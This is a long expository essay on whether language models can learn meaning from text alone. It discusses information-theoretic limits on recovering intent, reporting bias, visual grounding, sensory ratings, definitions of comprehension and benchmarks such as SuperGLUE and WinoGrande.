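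So the probabilities contain information about entailment. Sentence length explains little of the result, but other shortcuts, such as shared words, might explain some of it. The result is also harder to use against Bender and Koller because the researchers needed labelled examples to learn whether a higher score meant entailment or its absence, and the answer varied with the type of sentence. A learner with only text would have to find this out some other way.

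### A limit on recovering what someone meant

Cheng and Cotterell return to the intents in Bender and Koller's definition and ask how often any listener could recover them from the words alone. M is now the meaning the speaker intends, U the utterance, and C the context, which includes everything else that speaker and listener share. Uncertainty, or entropy, is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains once the listener has the words is

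H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains even when the listener has both the utterance and the context. Cheng and Cotterell call it irreducible and assume that it is usually small because people mostly understand each other. I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that context resolves and the words don't. It can be large. In one of their artificial languages, some utterances reveal nothing about the meaning on their own but identify it exactly once the listener knows the context.

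This uncertainty limits accuracy. If there are *n* possible meanings and a listener guesses correctly with probability *p*, then

*p* ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(*p*)] / log₂(*n* − 1)

H₂(*p*) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). The bound comes from Fano's inequality. Correcting a guess requires saying whether it was right, which takes H₂(*p*) bits on average, and, if it was wrong, which of the other *n* − 1 meanings was correct, which takes at most log₂(*n* − 1) bits. Together, these bits must be enough to resolve all the uncertainty the words left. A language model's internal representation of an utterance contains no information that was not in the utterance, so no amount of training can remove the limit.

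Suppose there are five possible meanings and the words leave one bit of uncertainty about which one is meant. A listener who is wrong 17 percent of the time needs about 0.66 bits to learn whether each guess was right. When the guess is wrong, picking out the right meaning from the other four takes 2 more bits, which adds 0.34 bits on average. The total is one bit, so accuracy cannot exceed about 83 percent.

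This is a ceiling, and the best possible accuracy may be much lower. A listener reaches 83 percent only if one meaning is very likely and the other four are equally unlikely. If each utterance leaves two equally likely meanings, the uncertainty is still one bit, but the best possible accuracy is 50 percent.

### Missing pronouns and darkish red

Cheng and Cotterell tested the bound on about 905,000 short Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the listener can infer it, so "Have chewing gum?" can mean "Do you have chewing gum?" About a fifth of the subtitles had a missing pronoun, and the task was to pick the right pronoun from 12 options. A simple baseline that copied the pronoun if it was there and otherwise guessed "I" got 85 percent right. The ceiling was about 93 percent. Small classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models with 2 to 14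 billion parameters stayed under the ceiling and hardly improved on the baseline.

The missing pronouns are harder than the average scores suggest. The baseline gets all the visible pronouns right, so its average of 85 percent means it guesses only about 26 percent of the missing ones correctly. An average of 93 percent would require guessing about 66 percent of them correctly.

The 93 percent ceiling is less informative. Cheng and Cotterell count 13 possible forms, one for each pronoun and one for a missing pronoun, and ignore the other words in the subtitle. With only that information, the best strategy is to always guess "I", so the true limit is the baseline's 85 percent and the ceiling is 8 points too high. A listener who uses the other words could beat the baseline, and in principle could exceed 93 percent. The models' results are stronger evidence, because the models had the other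 words and gained almost nothing from them. A single line of dialogue seems to contain little information about who is meant, at least for models of this size.

The second test used a game in which a speaker and a listener see the same three colour chips, and the speaker describes one of them, for example as "Darkish red". The data came from 38,975 rounds in which the listener picked the right chip. The models had to estimate the colour from the description alone. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.2 of the true colour, with each of the three colour dimensions running from 0 to 1. Every model scored below the ceiling of 70 percent.

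Because colours vary continuously, Cheng and Cotterell calculate a ceiling by dividing the colour space into regions around points at least 0.4 apart. They reason that any estimate within 0.2 of the true colour must fall in the right region, which is true for the central points but not for colours near a border. If two centres lie at 0 and 0.4 on a line, a colour at 0.19 belongs to the first region, but an estimate of 0.21 is 0.02 away and falls in the second. They also estimate the remaining uncertainty from a classifier's errors, and a classifier that misses something in the description makes the ceiling too low. The 70 percent figure is therefore best treated as a rough estimate, although the models stayed below the calculated ceiling at every tolerance tested.

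### What the bound says about learning

The people in the colour game did better because they could see the chips, not because they knew more about the word "red". Someone who had to name the colour from "Darkish red" alone would face the same limit as a model, and a native speaker of Mandarin who reads one subtitle cannot be sure who is supposed to have the chewing gum. So a listener can know what the words mean and still fail to recover the intent behind a single utterance. The bound limits what a listener can decode on one occasion, which is different from what a learner can find out about the language from many occasions.

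Models also rarely read a lone utterance. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, and they acknowledge that giving a model more context could help it to infer the meaning. If T is the surrounding text and R the rest of the context, the part that context resolves divides again:

I(M; C | U) = I(M; T | U) + I(M; R | U, T)

A model that reads the whole conversation can use the first term. If the line before "Have chewing gum?" was "My breath smells awful", the missing pronoun is probably "you". Only the second term measures what a reader cannot recover from the full text, and neither of the tests on natural language estimates it. It must vary greatly between kinds of text. It should be small for contracts, because their drafters try to put everything that matters into writing. It may be larger on a building site, where a shout of "Slab!" may mean "Bring me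 the stone slab," and a transcript of the whole morning might not show which slab the builder wanted.

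## What do writers leave unsaid, and do models recover it?

Writers tend to leave out what their readers already know and include what they will find interesting, so how often something appears in text is a poor guide to how often it occurs in the world. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call this mismatch reporting bias. It distorts the evidence about facts more than the evidence about grammar. A book about fruit might never mention that bananas are yellow, but its sentences will still show the order of adjectives and nouns.

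### Counting crashes

Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" was about 15 times as common as "was on time". Writers mentioned people's heads more than a thousand times as often as their gallbladders, though nearly everyone has both.

For crashes, there are real-world figures to compare with the text. The last column divides the mentions by the crashes.

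| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

These ratios are rough because the web pages also described crashes in other years and countries, but those extra crashes could hardly explain why a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash.

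In general,

mentions = occurrences × mentions per occurrence.

A learner that only counts phrases observes the left-hand side and can't separate the two factors on the right. More text of the same kind can often make up for a shortage of rare constructions, but it doesn't correct reporting bias. Ten times as much text would multiply every count by about ten, so "murdered" would still be four times as common as "breathed".

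A learner can recover some of what writers leave unsaid by considering why they bothered to say what they did. In Gordon and Van Durme's examples, "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and the "but" in "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses usually break. "The tree had no branches" is worth saying only if most trees have some. Such clues can be weak. "Molly handed me a blue pencil", for example, suggests only that pencils aren't always blue. Gordon and Van Durme also think that writers never state some basic knowledge, such as that people can't grab something out of reach.

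### Are bananas green?

Colour is a convenient test because researchers can easily ask people for the right answers. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found "green banana" more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. They also asked people how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colours. In the books, a colour word came directly before 20 percent of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as cars, but only 5.6 percent of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots.

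For the 198 objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour word that most often came before the object's name gave the right answer 44 percent of the time. GPT-2 got 40 percent right and RoBERTa 43 percent, so neither did better than counting. Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias "inherently limits" training on text alone.

Results from larger models soon cast doubt on that conclusion. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested models on the same objects, with five worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3 got 82 percent right. Google's PaLM got 53 percent with 8 billion parameters, 73 percent with 62 billion and 81 percent with 540 billion. As PaLM grew, its answers agreed more with people's and slightly less with the counts from books. Liu and colleagues examined ten of the largest model's errors and found only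 one clear mistake, the answer that picnic baskets are red.

Models in the same family generally learn from the same text, so PaLM's improvement with size suggests that the text contained the typical colours and the smaller models missed them. Counts of neighbouring words also miss a lot of evidence, such as "Bananas are yellow" and "The bananas were still green", where "still" implies that the colour will change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the large models may partly be remembering longer passages that state the colour, but those passages are also part of the text.

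Recent models that take images have trouble with the reverse case, in which an object has an unusual colour. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that most models tested got only about 30 percent of such colours right. They may be giving the object's usual colour instead of the one in the picture.

### Do pictures supply what text leaves out?

A photograph of a banana shows its colour whether or not anyone mentions it. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, tested whether image networks retain such facts. They converted photographs to greyscale, fed them to a network, and trained a simple classifier to read the object's usual colour from the network's internal activity. They then tested the classifier on kinds of object that were not in its training data. For DINOv2, a family of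 networks trained on images without captions, the classifier was right 42 percent of the time with the smallest network and 48 percent with the largest. Always guessing the most common colour would be right 14 percent of the time.

Models that connect pictures with words usually learn the connection from captions, and people leave out the obvious in captions too. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only 0.1 percent of the captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, describe where one thing is in relation to another. Someone who photographs a cat to the left of a dog will probably write "a cat and a dog", without mentioning their positions or what is absent from the picture.

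Kamath and colleagues tested whether models trained to match these images with their captions could tell if one household object was on, under, left of or right of another. The smallest model scored 31 percent and the four larger ones scored between 26 and 28 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help either.

They blame the captions, but how the model learns is probably also a cause. Even 0.1 percent of two billion captions is two million. A model trained this way can usually match a picture with its caption by recognising the objects, so the task rarely requires it to learn what "left of" means.

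People include more of what they usually leave out when instructions ask for it. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, two captions contained a relevant negative and two described what came before or after the scene. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. The effect on models is less certain because the researchers had the resources for only a small training experiment, on counting. Extra training on 26,000 examples raised one model's score from 49.8 to 54.4 percent when 39 percent of the examples involved counting, and to 50.7 percent when few did. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was nearly perfect on spatial relations but scored only 65 percent on negation. Newer models may do better.

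Pictures could also improve what a model can say about the world when it has no picture in front of it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, tested this with 1,400 written multiple-choice questions, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, or whether your elbows are higher than your hips when your hands are behind your back. They compared four text-only models with versions that had also learned from images. The image-trained versions scored only 2.3 points higher on average. The best model of all, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69 percent and people scored 86. (The researchers had used the same Claude model to draft questions, which may have helped its score.)

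### Colour wheels and people who have never seen one

Text contains a surprising amount of information about how things look and sound. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, tastes and other sensations. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six modalities. When the researchers used the models' ratings to place similar colours close together, they formed the colour wheel. The pitches formed a spiral, as they do for people, who hear notes an octave apart as alike. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) describes a similar colour circle in the internal activity of language models.

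Many websites explain colour wheels and octaves, so the models may have picked up some of this from explicit lessons. If so, the result is less impressive as learning, but it still shows that the information is in the text.

People blind from birth show how much of this knowledge a person can get without sight. In 2019 Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults to rate the similarity of verbs, including verbs of seeing such as "peek" and "stare". For the visual verbs, the researchers found no detectable difference between the two groups' ratings.

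The evidence on colour is more mixed. In 2021 Judy Kim and colleagues reported that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups thought two bananas were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar reasons. In an earlier experiment, which Yang, Wang and colleagues cite, Kim's team had people sort animals by appearance. Blind and sighted people largely agreed about shape and skin texture but not about colour, even though sighted people find colour easier to put into words than shape or texture.

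Kim proposes that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, rather than from remembered descriptions. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers, but not that its breast is red. Large language models are good at the arbitrary colour facts that blind people often miss, probably because they were trained on far more descriptions than anyone hears. The comparison between blind people and models is loose, since blind people have other senses.

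### Ratings of thousands of words

The most detailed evidence against learning perception from text comes from *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). Four models rated about 4,442 words on 18 features that people had already rated. Seven features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, were not directly about the senses or movement. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about actions with parts of the body.

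People disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well two people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of features for which they found no evidence that the model agreed with a person less than another person did.

| Features | GPT-3.5, text only | PaLM, text only | GPT-4, text and images | Gemini, text and images |
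|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other than senses and movement | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Senses | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Movement | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Across the four models, the totals are 16 of 28 comparisons for the first group, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement.

Xu and colleagues then checked whether training on images had helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the features most closely related to vision in people's ratings, such as how easy something is to picture. The strength of that relationship explained 70 percent of the variation in improvement between features, and 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. This suggests that images helped, but the comparison covers 18 features, and GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than training on images. Gemini, which was also trained on images, still fell short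 of people on every sensory feature.

Newer models do much better on sensory ratings. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 models rate 751 nouns and compared the results with people's average ratings. The leading models' sensory ratings correlated with people's at between 0.84 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. Training on images does not seem to be essential. Qwen 3 8B, trained only on text, reached 0.81, while the image-trained Qwen 3-VL 8B reached 0.30. Size mattered more within Llama 3.1, another text-only family, where the correlation rose from −0.16 with 8 billion parameters to 0.73 with 70 billion.

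The leading models are still weak on movement, where none scored above 0.58, and larger models were not reliably better. If the models had simply memorised published ratings, they should have done well on movement too.

A model that can rate these features when asked may still not use them as people do. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked models what came to mind for abstract nouns like "justice", the models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. The correlation between any model's pattern of answers and people's was at most 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between two groups of people.

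### A camera on a child's head

A learner with very little text might gain more from pictures. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and transcribed speech from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match each utterance with the video from that moment. Given a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's recordings, it chose the right frame 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

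The network learned from recordings of only about 1 percent of the child's waking hours, so even a small sample of experience can be enough to connect some words with things. It had no built-in rules for learning words, but it received transcripts instead of raw speech. The test covered just 22 concepts, and the network did much worse with photographs of objects from outside the child's home.

Pictures help less with language in general. Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas trained networks on different amounts of text, with and without images. The images helped the networks learn word meanings almost only when text was scarce, and sometimes the benefit disappeared once the networks could also learn from the surrounding words. For grammar, Theodor Amariucai and Alex Warstadt found in 2023 that adding images did no harm but gave no consistent benefit, though they had the resources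 for only a few training runs. BabyLM's image-trained entries were also disappointing. Current networks may use images badly, but one would also expect pictures to help least with grammar, since word order is already visible in the text.

### What is missing altogether?

Text gives a distorted picture of how often things happen, but a good learner can correct some of the distortion. The learner can also infer a fact that nobody states directly, such as how bananas ripen, if the fact affects how people write about other things. It cannot recover facts that leave no such trace, such as the colour of a pencil that somebody used once and never mentioned.

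It is less clear why models are bad at rating movement. People can rate how much they use their hands or torso in dealing with something, so they could also describe it in words, but they seldom have a reason to. If that is the cause, text written to describe these movements might help, just as better instructions produced more informative captions.

No description can connect a word to a sensation or movement. Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, imagine someone at dinner saying "That knife is dirty." To say this, the speaker has to recognise the knife and the dried food on it, and a helpful listener has to find the same knife and replace it. A model can learn from text what dirty knives are like and what a good host does about them. To spot one on the table, it also needs a camera and some practice matching images to words, though Vong's network suggests that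 common objects might not require much practice.

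## What would full language understanding require?

Rogers doubted in 2021 that web text is enough for language understanding. Whether it is enough depends on what the learner has to be able to do. Researchers have proposed several standards, and a model could meet one while falling far short of another. For example, the same body of text can be enough for a model to learn subject–verb agreement but too little for it to learn what "let alone" means. A model can also learn from text what a good host does about a dirty knife and still be unable to find the knife.

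### Answering questions about a story

The proposals are easier to compare with a short story from *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020). In the story, it is raining, and a dog called Rover runs outside when Allie arrives, barks when he feels the rain, and runs back in.

In *Towards the Machine Comprehension of Text*, Burges (2013) proposed the simplest standard. A machine understands a passage if it can answer every question about it that most native speakers can answer, and those speakers agree that each reply answers the question and contains nothing irrelevant. Burges preferred this to Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, because a machine could fail that test by being too clever, which its users would probably not mind.

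To meet Burges's standard, a machine would have to say where Rover ends up and why he went back in, but it would not have to recognise a dog by sight. Because the questions and answers are all in words, the octopus on the cable could meet the standard without ever seeing a bear.

Oddly, under this standard a machine could fail every hard question about a difficult text, such as an insurance contract, and still count as understanding it, because most native speakers can't answer those questions either. "Every question" also doesn't specify which questions a tester should ask.

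Dunietz and colleagues tried to write such a list for stories. They complain that test designers usually look for difficult questions, which they compare to training for a sprint by copying whatever looks hard in the gym. People who write questions also skip what seems obvious to them, though a machine may not know it. Drawing on research into how people read, Dunietz and colleagues start instead from four things that readers keep track of:

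- where people and things are, and where events take place
- what happens, in what order, and how long each state lasts
- how one event physically leads to another
- how characters' beliefs, wishes and feelings lead them to act

The last of these takes the most explaining. Rover runs inside because he is outside, it is raining, rain falls on things outside but not inside, and most dogs would rather stay dry. The story includes only the rain and Rover's movements, so readers have to supply the rest.

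They wrote 201 multiple-choice questions of this kind about two stories from a collection of English exams for Chinese schoolchildren. The questions formed 98 groups, and those within a group were different wordings of the same question. XLNet, a leading language model at the time, scored 82 percent on the exams' own questions but only 37 percent on the new ones, where guessing would score 15 percent. Two of the researchers' colleagues averaged 96 percent.

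XLNet answered 37 percent of single questions correctly, but got every version right in only 20 percent of the groups. A reader who knew about a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would have the same score on single questions, but would get about 29 percent of the groups right. Some of XLNet's correct answers therefore seem to have depended on the wording. The model is long out of date and the test used only two stories, but the gap between its two scores shows how much depends on which questions the testers think to ask. Dunietz and colleagues call their list a lower bound because it leaves out things such as a story's message.

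### Language and thought

Knowing that dogs dislike rain may not be part of knowing a language. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal from functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, including what words mean and how their meanings combine. Functional competence is the ability to use the language in the world, which requires reasoning, knowing facts, keeping track of a situation, and working out what other people think and want. A reader needs formal competence to know that Rover was the one who ran, and functional competence to know why Rover ran.

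They base this division on evidence from the brain. A network of areas, usually on the left side, responds when people read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. A stroke can destroy nearly all of a person's language but leave them able to play chess and do sums. People with semantic dementia have roughly the opposite problem. They can still speak, but they struggle with facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin.

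The distinction helps to interpret failures, because a chatbot that gets a sum wrong may still be good at English. But if understanding language includes functional competence, it involves a large part of human thought, and asking whether text is enough for it is close to asking whether text is enough for intelligence. Mahowald and colleagues think a model could in principle learn much of functional competence from text, because people put much of what they know into words.

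The boundary between formal and functional competence is least clear for meaning. Mahowald and colleagues count the way word meanings combine as formal. Yet their example of the gap between the two competences is that models accept "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but have trouble inferring that if the syntax improves, the semantics does too. That inference is what the construction means, so by their definition it should belong to formal competence.

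In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) argue that the brain's language system alone reaches only a shallow understanding, a rough meaning based on how people use words. It responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog, so it apparently doesn't check sentences against knowledge of the world. For deep understanding, they argue, the brain has to pass the result on to other systems, which build models of minds, objects and places or draw on memory and perception. A person who understood the Rover story deeply would use some of these systems to represent the yard, the rain and the dog's wish to stay dry.

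The evidence is strongest for the system for thinking about other minds. One area on the right side of the brain responds both when people think about what someone believes and when they read a story that depends on a character's beliefs, even if nobody asks them about those beliefs. The evidence is weaker for the systems that handle physical reasoning and places, and some studies have found no sign that the language system passes information to them.

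Casto and colleagues also warn that activity in the relevant brain area does not prove that someone has understood, because a person can try to picture a confusing description and fail. Testing their theory properly would require a way to measure depth of understanding from behaviour, and researchers have not agreed on one.

The theory does not imply that a machine needs more than text to understand language fully. Engineers can connect a language model to separate programs for vision or physics, but Casto and colleagues also cite evidence that models trained only on text can develop their own specialised parts for language and other kinds of thinking.

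### Does it matter what happens inside?

In *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, Moore (2022) argues that reliable answers are necessary for understanding but may not be enough. If they were enough, a gigantic table listing a sensible reply to every possible message would understand English. Moore also thinks that someone who blurts out the right answer without thinking has not understood the question. On Moore's view, a listener understands if the words produce an internal representation close enough to the one the speaker intended. People can usually assume such a match with each other because their minds are similar, but they can't assume it with a machine.

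Researchers can test for simple representations. Millière and Buckner describe how they would do it for singular and plural subjects:

1. Train a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.
2. Alter only that part of the activity and see whether the model's choice of verb changes to match.
3. Look at cases where the model chose the wrong verb. If its activity registered "plural" for a singular subject, and switching it to "singular" corrects the verb, a wrong representation probably caused the mistake.

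The same method might show whether a model represents Rover as indoors at the end of the story. It would be much harder to show that this representation is close enough to a person's because, as Moore acknowledges, people's representations are difficult to measure.

Moore also suggests testing whether models share people's habits, such as the tendency in Western countries to associate earlier events with the left. Sharing this habit would be a strange requirement for understanding, since someone without it can still understand "earlier".

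### When models passed the test

Researchers have mostly relied on collections of tests instead of a definition of language understanding. *SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced a collection of eight language tasks. The best model in the paper scored nearly 20 points below people, and SuperGLUE's creators expected that gap to be hard to close. On 29 December 2020, about nineteen months later, Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 89.9, compared with 89.8 for people.

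The table gives the scores reported in *DeBERTa* (2020), averaged where a task has two.

| Task | People | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| Questions that draw on several sentences | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| Filling in missing names in news stories | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| Whether one text follows from another (first set) | 97.4 | 96.1 |
| Whether one text follows from another (second set) | 93.6 | 93.2 |
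| Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 80.0 | 76.4 |
| Choosing a likely cause or effect | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| What a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 95.9 |

DeBERTa scored below people on five of the eight tasks. It won overall because of one reading task on which people averaged only 67. Without that task, people would lead by 93.1 to 91.9. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculated the result using a method that included two sets of questions the official average leaves out, and put DeBERTa at 98.7 percent of the human level.

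Even the model's creators wrote that it had "by no means" reached human-level understanding. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) suggested that researchers might need harder tests, just as SuperGLUE had replaced the easier GLUE.

Higher scores on all eight tasks would not have settled the matter either, because models can find shortcuts. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* gives an example of the kind of sentence used in the pronoun task: "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster." In a second version, the last word is "slower", so "it" refers to the truck. A model can interpret both sentences correctly by associating sports cars with speed and mail trucks with slowness, without knowing what it means for one vehicle to pass another.

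Tests also leave out most combinations of the things they test. Millière and Buckner describe experiments that trained networks on artificial data in which phrases like "in the house" modified only the object of a sentence. The networks handled known words in familiar structures almost perfectly, but failed almost completely when such a phrase modified the subject. Later researchers traced some of these failures to quirks in how the test represented meaning. Removing the quirks improved the networks' results significantly, so a test can underestimate a model's ability as well as overestimate it.

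The human standard is uncertain too, because people differ in how deeply they understand the same words. Casto and colleagues mention the listener's interest, alertness, experience and ability to form mental images as factors. A patient will probably take in more of a doctor's account of a treatment after being diagnosed than before. Anyone who uses people as the standard therefore has to specify whether they mean an expert paying close attention or someone half-listening.

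In *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, Manning (2022) argues that understanding is always a matter of degree. Manning's example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has only read about one in a description of a wedding lacks some of what a person who has held one knows about the word, but still knows something about its place in Indian life. For Manning, a word's meaning is its network of connections to objects and to other words. By that standard, language models certainly learn meanings, though often incomplete ones, and there is no obvious point at which a network becomes complete.

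### Do the demands just keep rising?

The history of the pronoun test could make readers suspect that no result would satisfy the sceptics. Three computer scientists proposed it in 2012 as a better test than Turing's, and in 2016 the winner of a competition got only 58 percent right. GPT-3 got nearly 90 percent of a similar set right in 2020, and other models soon reached about 97. By then online crowd workers had written the sentences for a new collection of 44,000, called WinoGrande, and its designers had discarded those that a simple program could solve too easily. Models got close to 90 percent on those as well, compared with 94 for people. A later study gave credit only when a model got both versions of a sentence right, and models again fell well behind people.

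That last change was fair, because the test used pairs from the start and WinoGrande had separated some of them. It corrected a faulty measurement of an ability. Demanding a new ability each time a machine masters the old one is different, because it makes a sceptic's position impossible to refute.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) accuse sceptics of this, calling it "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism" (quoted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, 2026, a set of notes on their article).

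They argue that leading models already have general intelligence, a broader claim than that the models understand language. In Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they judge models the way people judge one another, on increasingly demanding evidence. The first level is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold-medal performance in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary science, which they don't require because few people achieve it. They conclude that leading models have reached the first two levels. The argument's strength is that anyone who rejects it has to explain why the same evidence is enough to credit a human stranger with general intelligence.

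Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, answer that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. Pigeons have learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen, without showing any wider ability to reason. In an experiment on the reliability of news sources, models often gave the same ratings as people. But when evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgment, while models tended to give confident ratings. The researchers also cite medical models that stay accurate when key information is missing.

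The medical result is the most worrying, because a model that can answer a question without the information it depends on probably isn't using that information when it has it. The pigeon comparison is weaker, because a wide range of skills rules out many of the simpler explanations that could account for a single skill.

More test scores are unlikely to end this dispute, because one side judges understanding mainly by behaviour and the other by the process behind it. To apply Burges's definition, we still need to find out how often leading models fail on questions that most people can answer. Even if they never failed, there would still be room for doubt under Moore's definition.

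### One ability in detail

A specification is easier to write for a single ability, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. The reader has to identify the person or thing that a word like "it" or "she" stands for, or recognise that the text does not settle it. Several kinds of information can give the answer, and each needs its own contrast:

| What settles it | Contrast |
|---|---|
| Grammar | The boy said the girl likes him. / The boy said the girl likes herself. |
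| The meaning of another word | I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full. / … until it was empty. |
| Knowledge that conflicts with a word association | The mail truck passed the sports car because it was going faster. / … going slower. |
| An earlier sentence | Beth is a dentist. Ann phoned Beth because she had toothache. / Ann is a dentist. Ann phoned Beth because she had toothache. |
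| Nothing | Ann told Beth that she had won. |

The water example comes from Quanta Magazine. A model that relied on word associations would get both versions of the original sports-car sentence right and both versions in the table wrong. A fuller test should therefore include both pairs and give credit only when the model gets both versions of a sentence right. Random guessing between two candidates would then score 25 percent on average.

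The human baseline depends on the sentences. People scored 100 percent on SuperGLUE's pronoun task and about 94 percent on WinoGrande, whose sentences vary in quality because crowd workers wrote them. In "Ann told Beth that she had won", "she" could be either woman, so neither name is the correct answer. A tester would have to record how often people choose each woman or say they can't tell, and compare the model's answers with those frequencies.

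Direct evidence in a corpus would be sentences in which another cue shows what the pronoun refers to. In "The bus passed the trucks because they were going slowly", "they" must refer to the trucks because it is plural. Indirect evidence would include descriptions of pouring and overtaking that contain no pronouns, such as "The waiter filled the cup from the bottle." Removing the direct evidence from a particular model's training data could then show whether the indirect evidence is enough for that model.

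Results so far suggest that web text contains a good deal of this evidence. Zhang and colleagues' networks learned to interpret pronouns that require common sense mainly as the training text increased from 1 billion to 30 billion words. GPT-3's score of nearly 90 percent also supports this, though some of the test sentences could be solved by shortcuts. The WinoGrande scores are weaker evidence about ordinary text, because the best models had also trained on thousands of WinoGrande examples.

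This covers only written pronouns. In speech, "it" can refer to something nobody has mentioned, such as the dirty knife on the table. The specification has to either include or exclude such cases, and a text-only model will fail it if they are included.

### Could anyone write the whole list?

A complete inventory would need an entry like this for every ability, specifying whose performance sets the standard, what score counts as a pass, and whether the learner may use anything besides text. It would also have to cover how abilities interact. A list of 100 abilities has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Many of these combinations would need no separate test, but someone would have to find out which ones do.

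Knowledge of the world is harder to list than grammar. Early AI researchers tried to program in everything a machine would need to know to understand news and fiction, and they failed because so much of it is unwritten. Burges describes a circular problem in which a machine needs a rich model of the world to understand language, but has to process language to build that model.

Even for the Rover story, an explanation has no natural stopping point. One person might say that Rover returned because dogs dislike rain, while another might add that dogs dislike rain because they dislike getting wet. Dunietz and colleagues suggest merging several people's explanations and giving more weight to the points they share. This makes the scoring fairer but doesn't determine where an explanation should end.

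There may be no complete list of the ways people use language. Mahowald and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of the word "Water!" It can be a plea from someone dying of thirst, a hiker's warning about a hidden stream, or an impatient order to a waiter. People can always find another use for the word, and listeners will usually understand.

For some purposes, testers could use a random sample of questions instead of a list of abilities. If a model answered 3,000 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, its error rate on questions of that kind would very likely be below 1 in 1,000. But the testers would still have to decide which passages and questions to draw from. For example, a random sample of what people ask search engines would contain very few questions about whether Rover was still wet when he got back inside.
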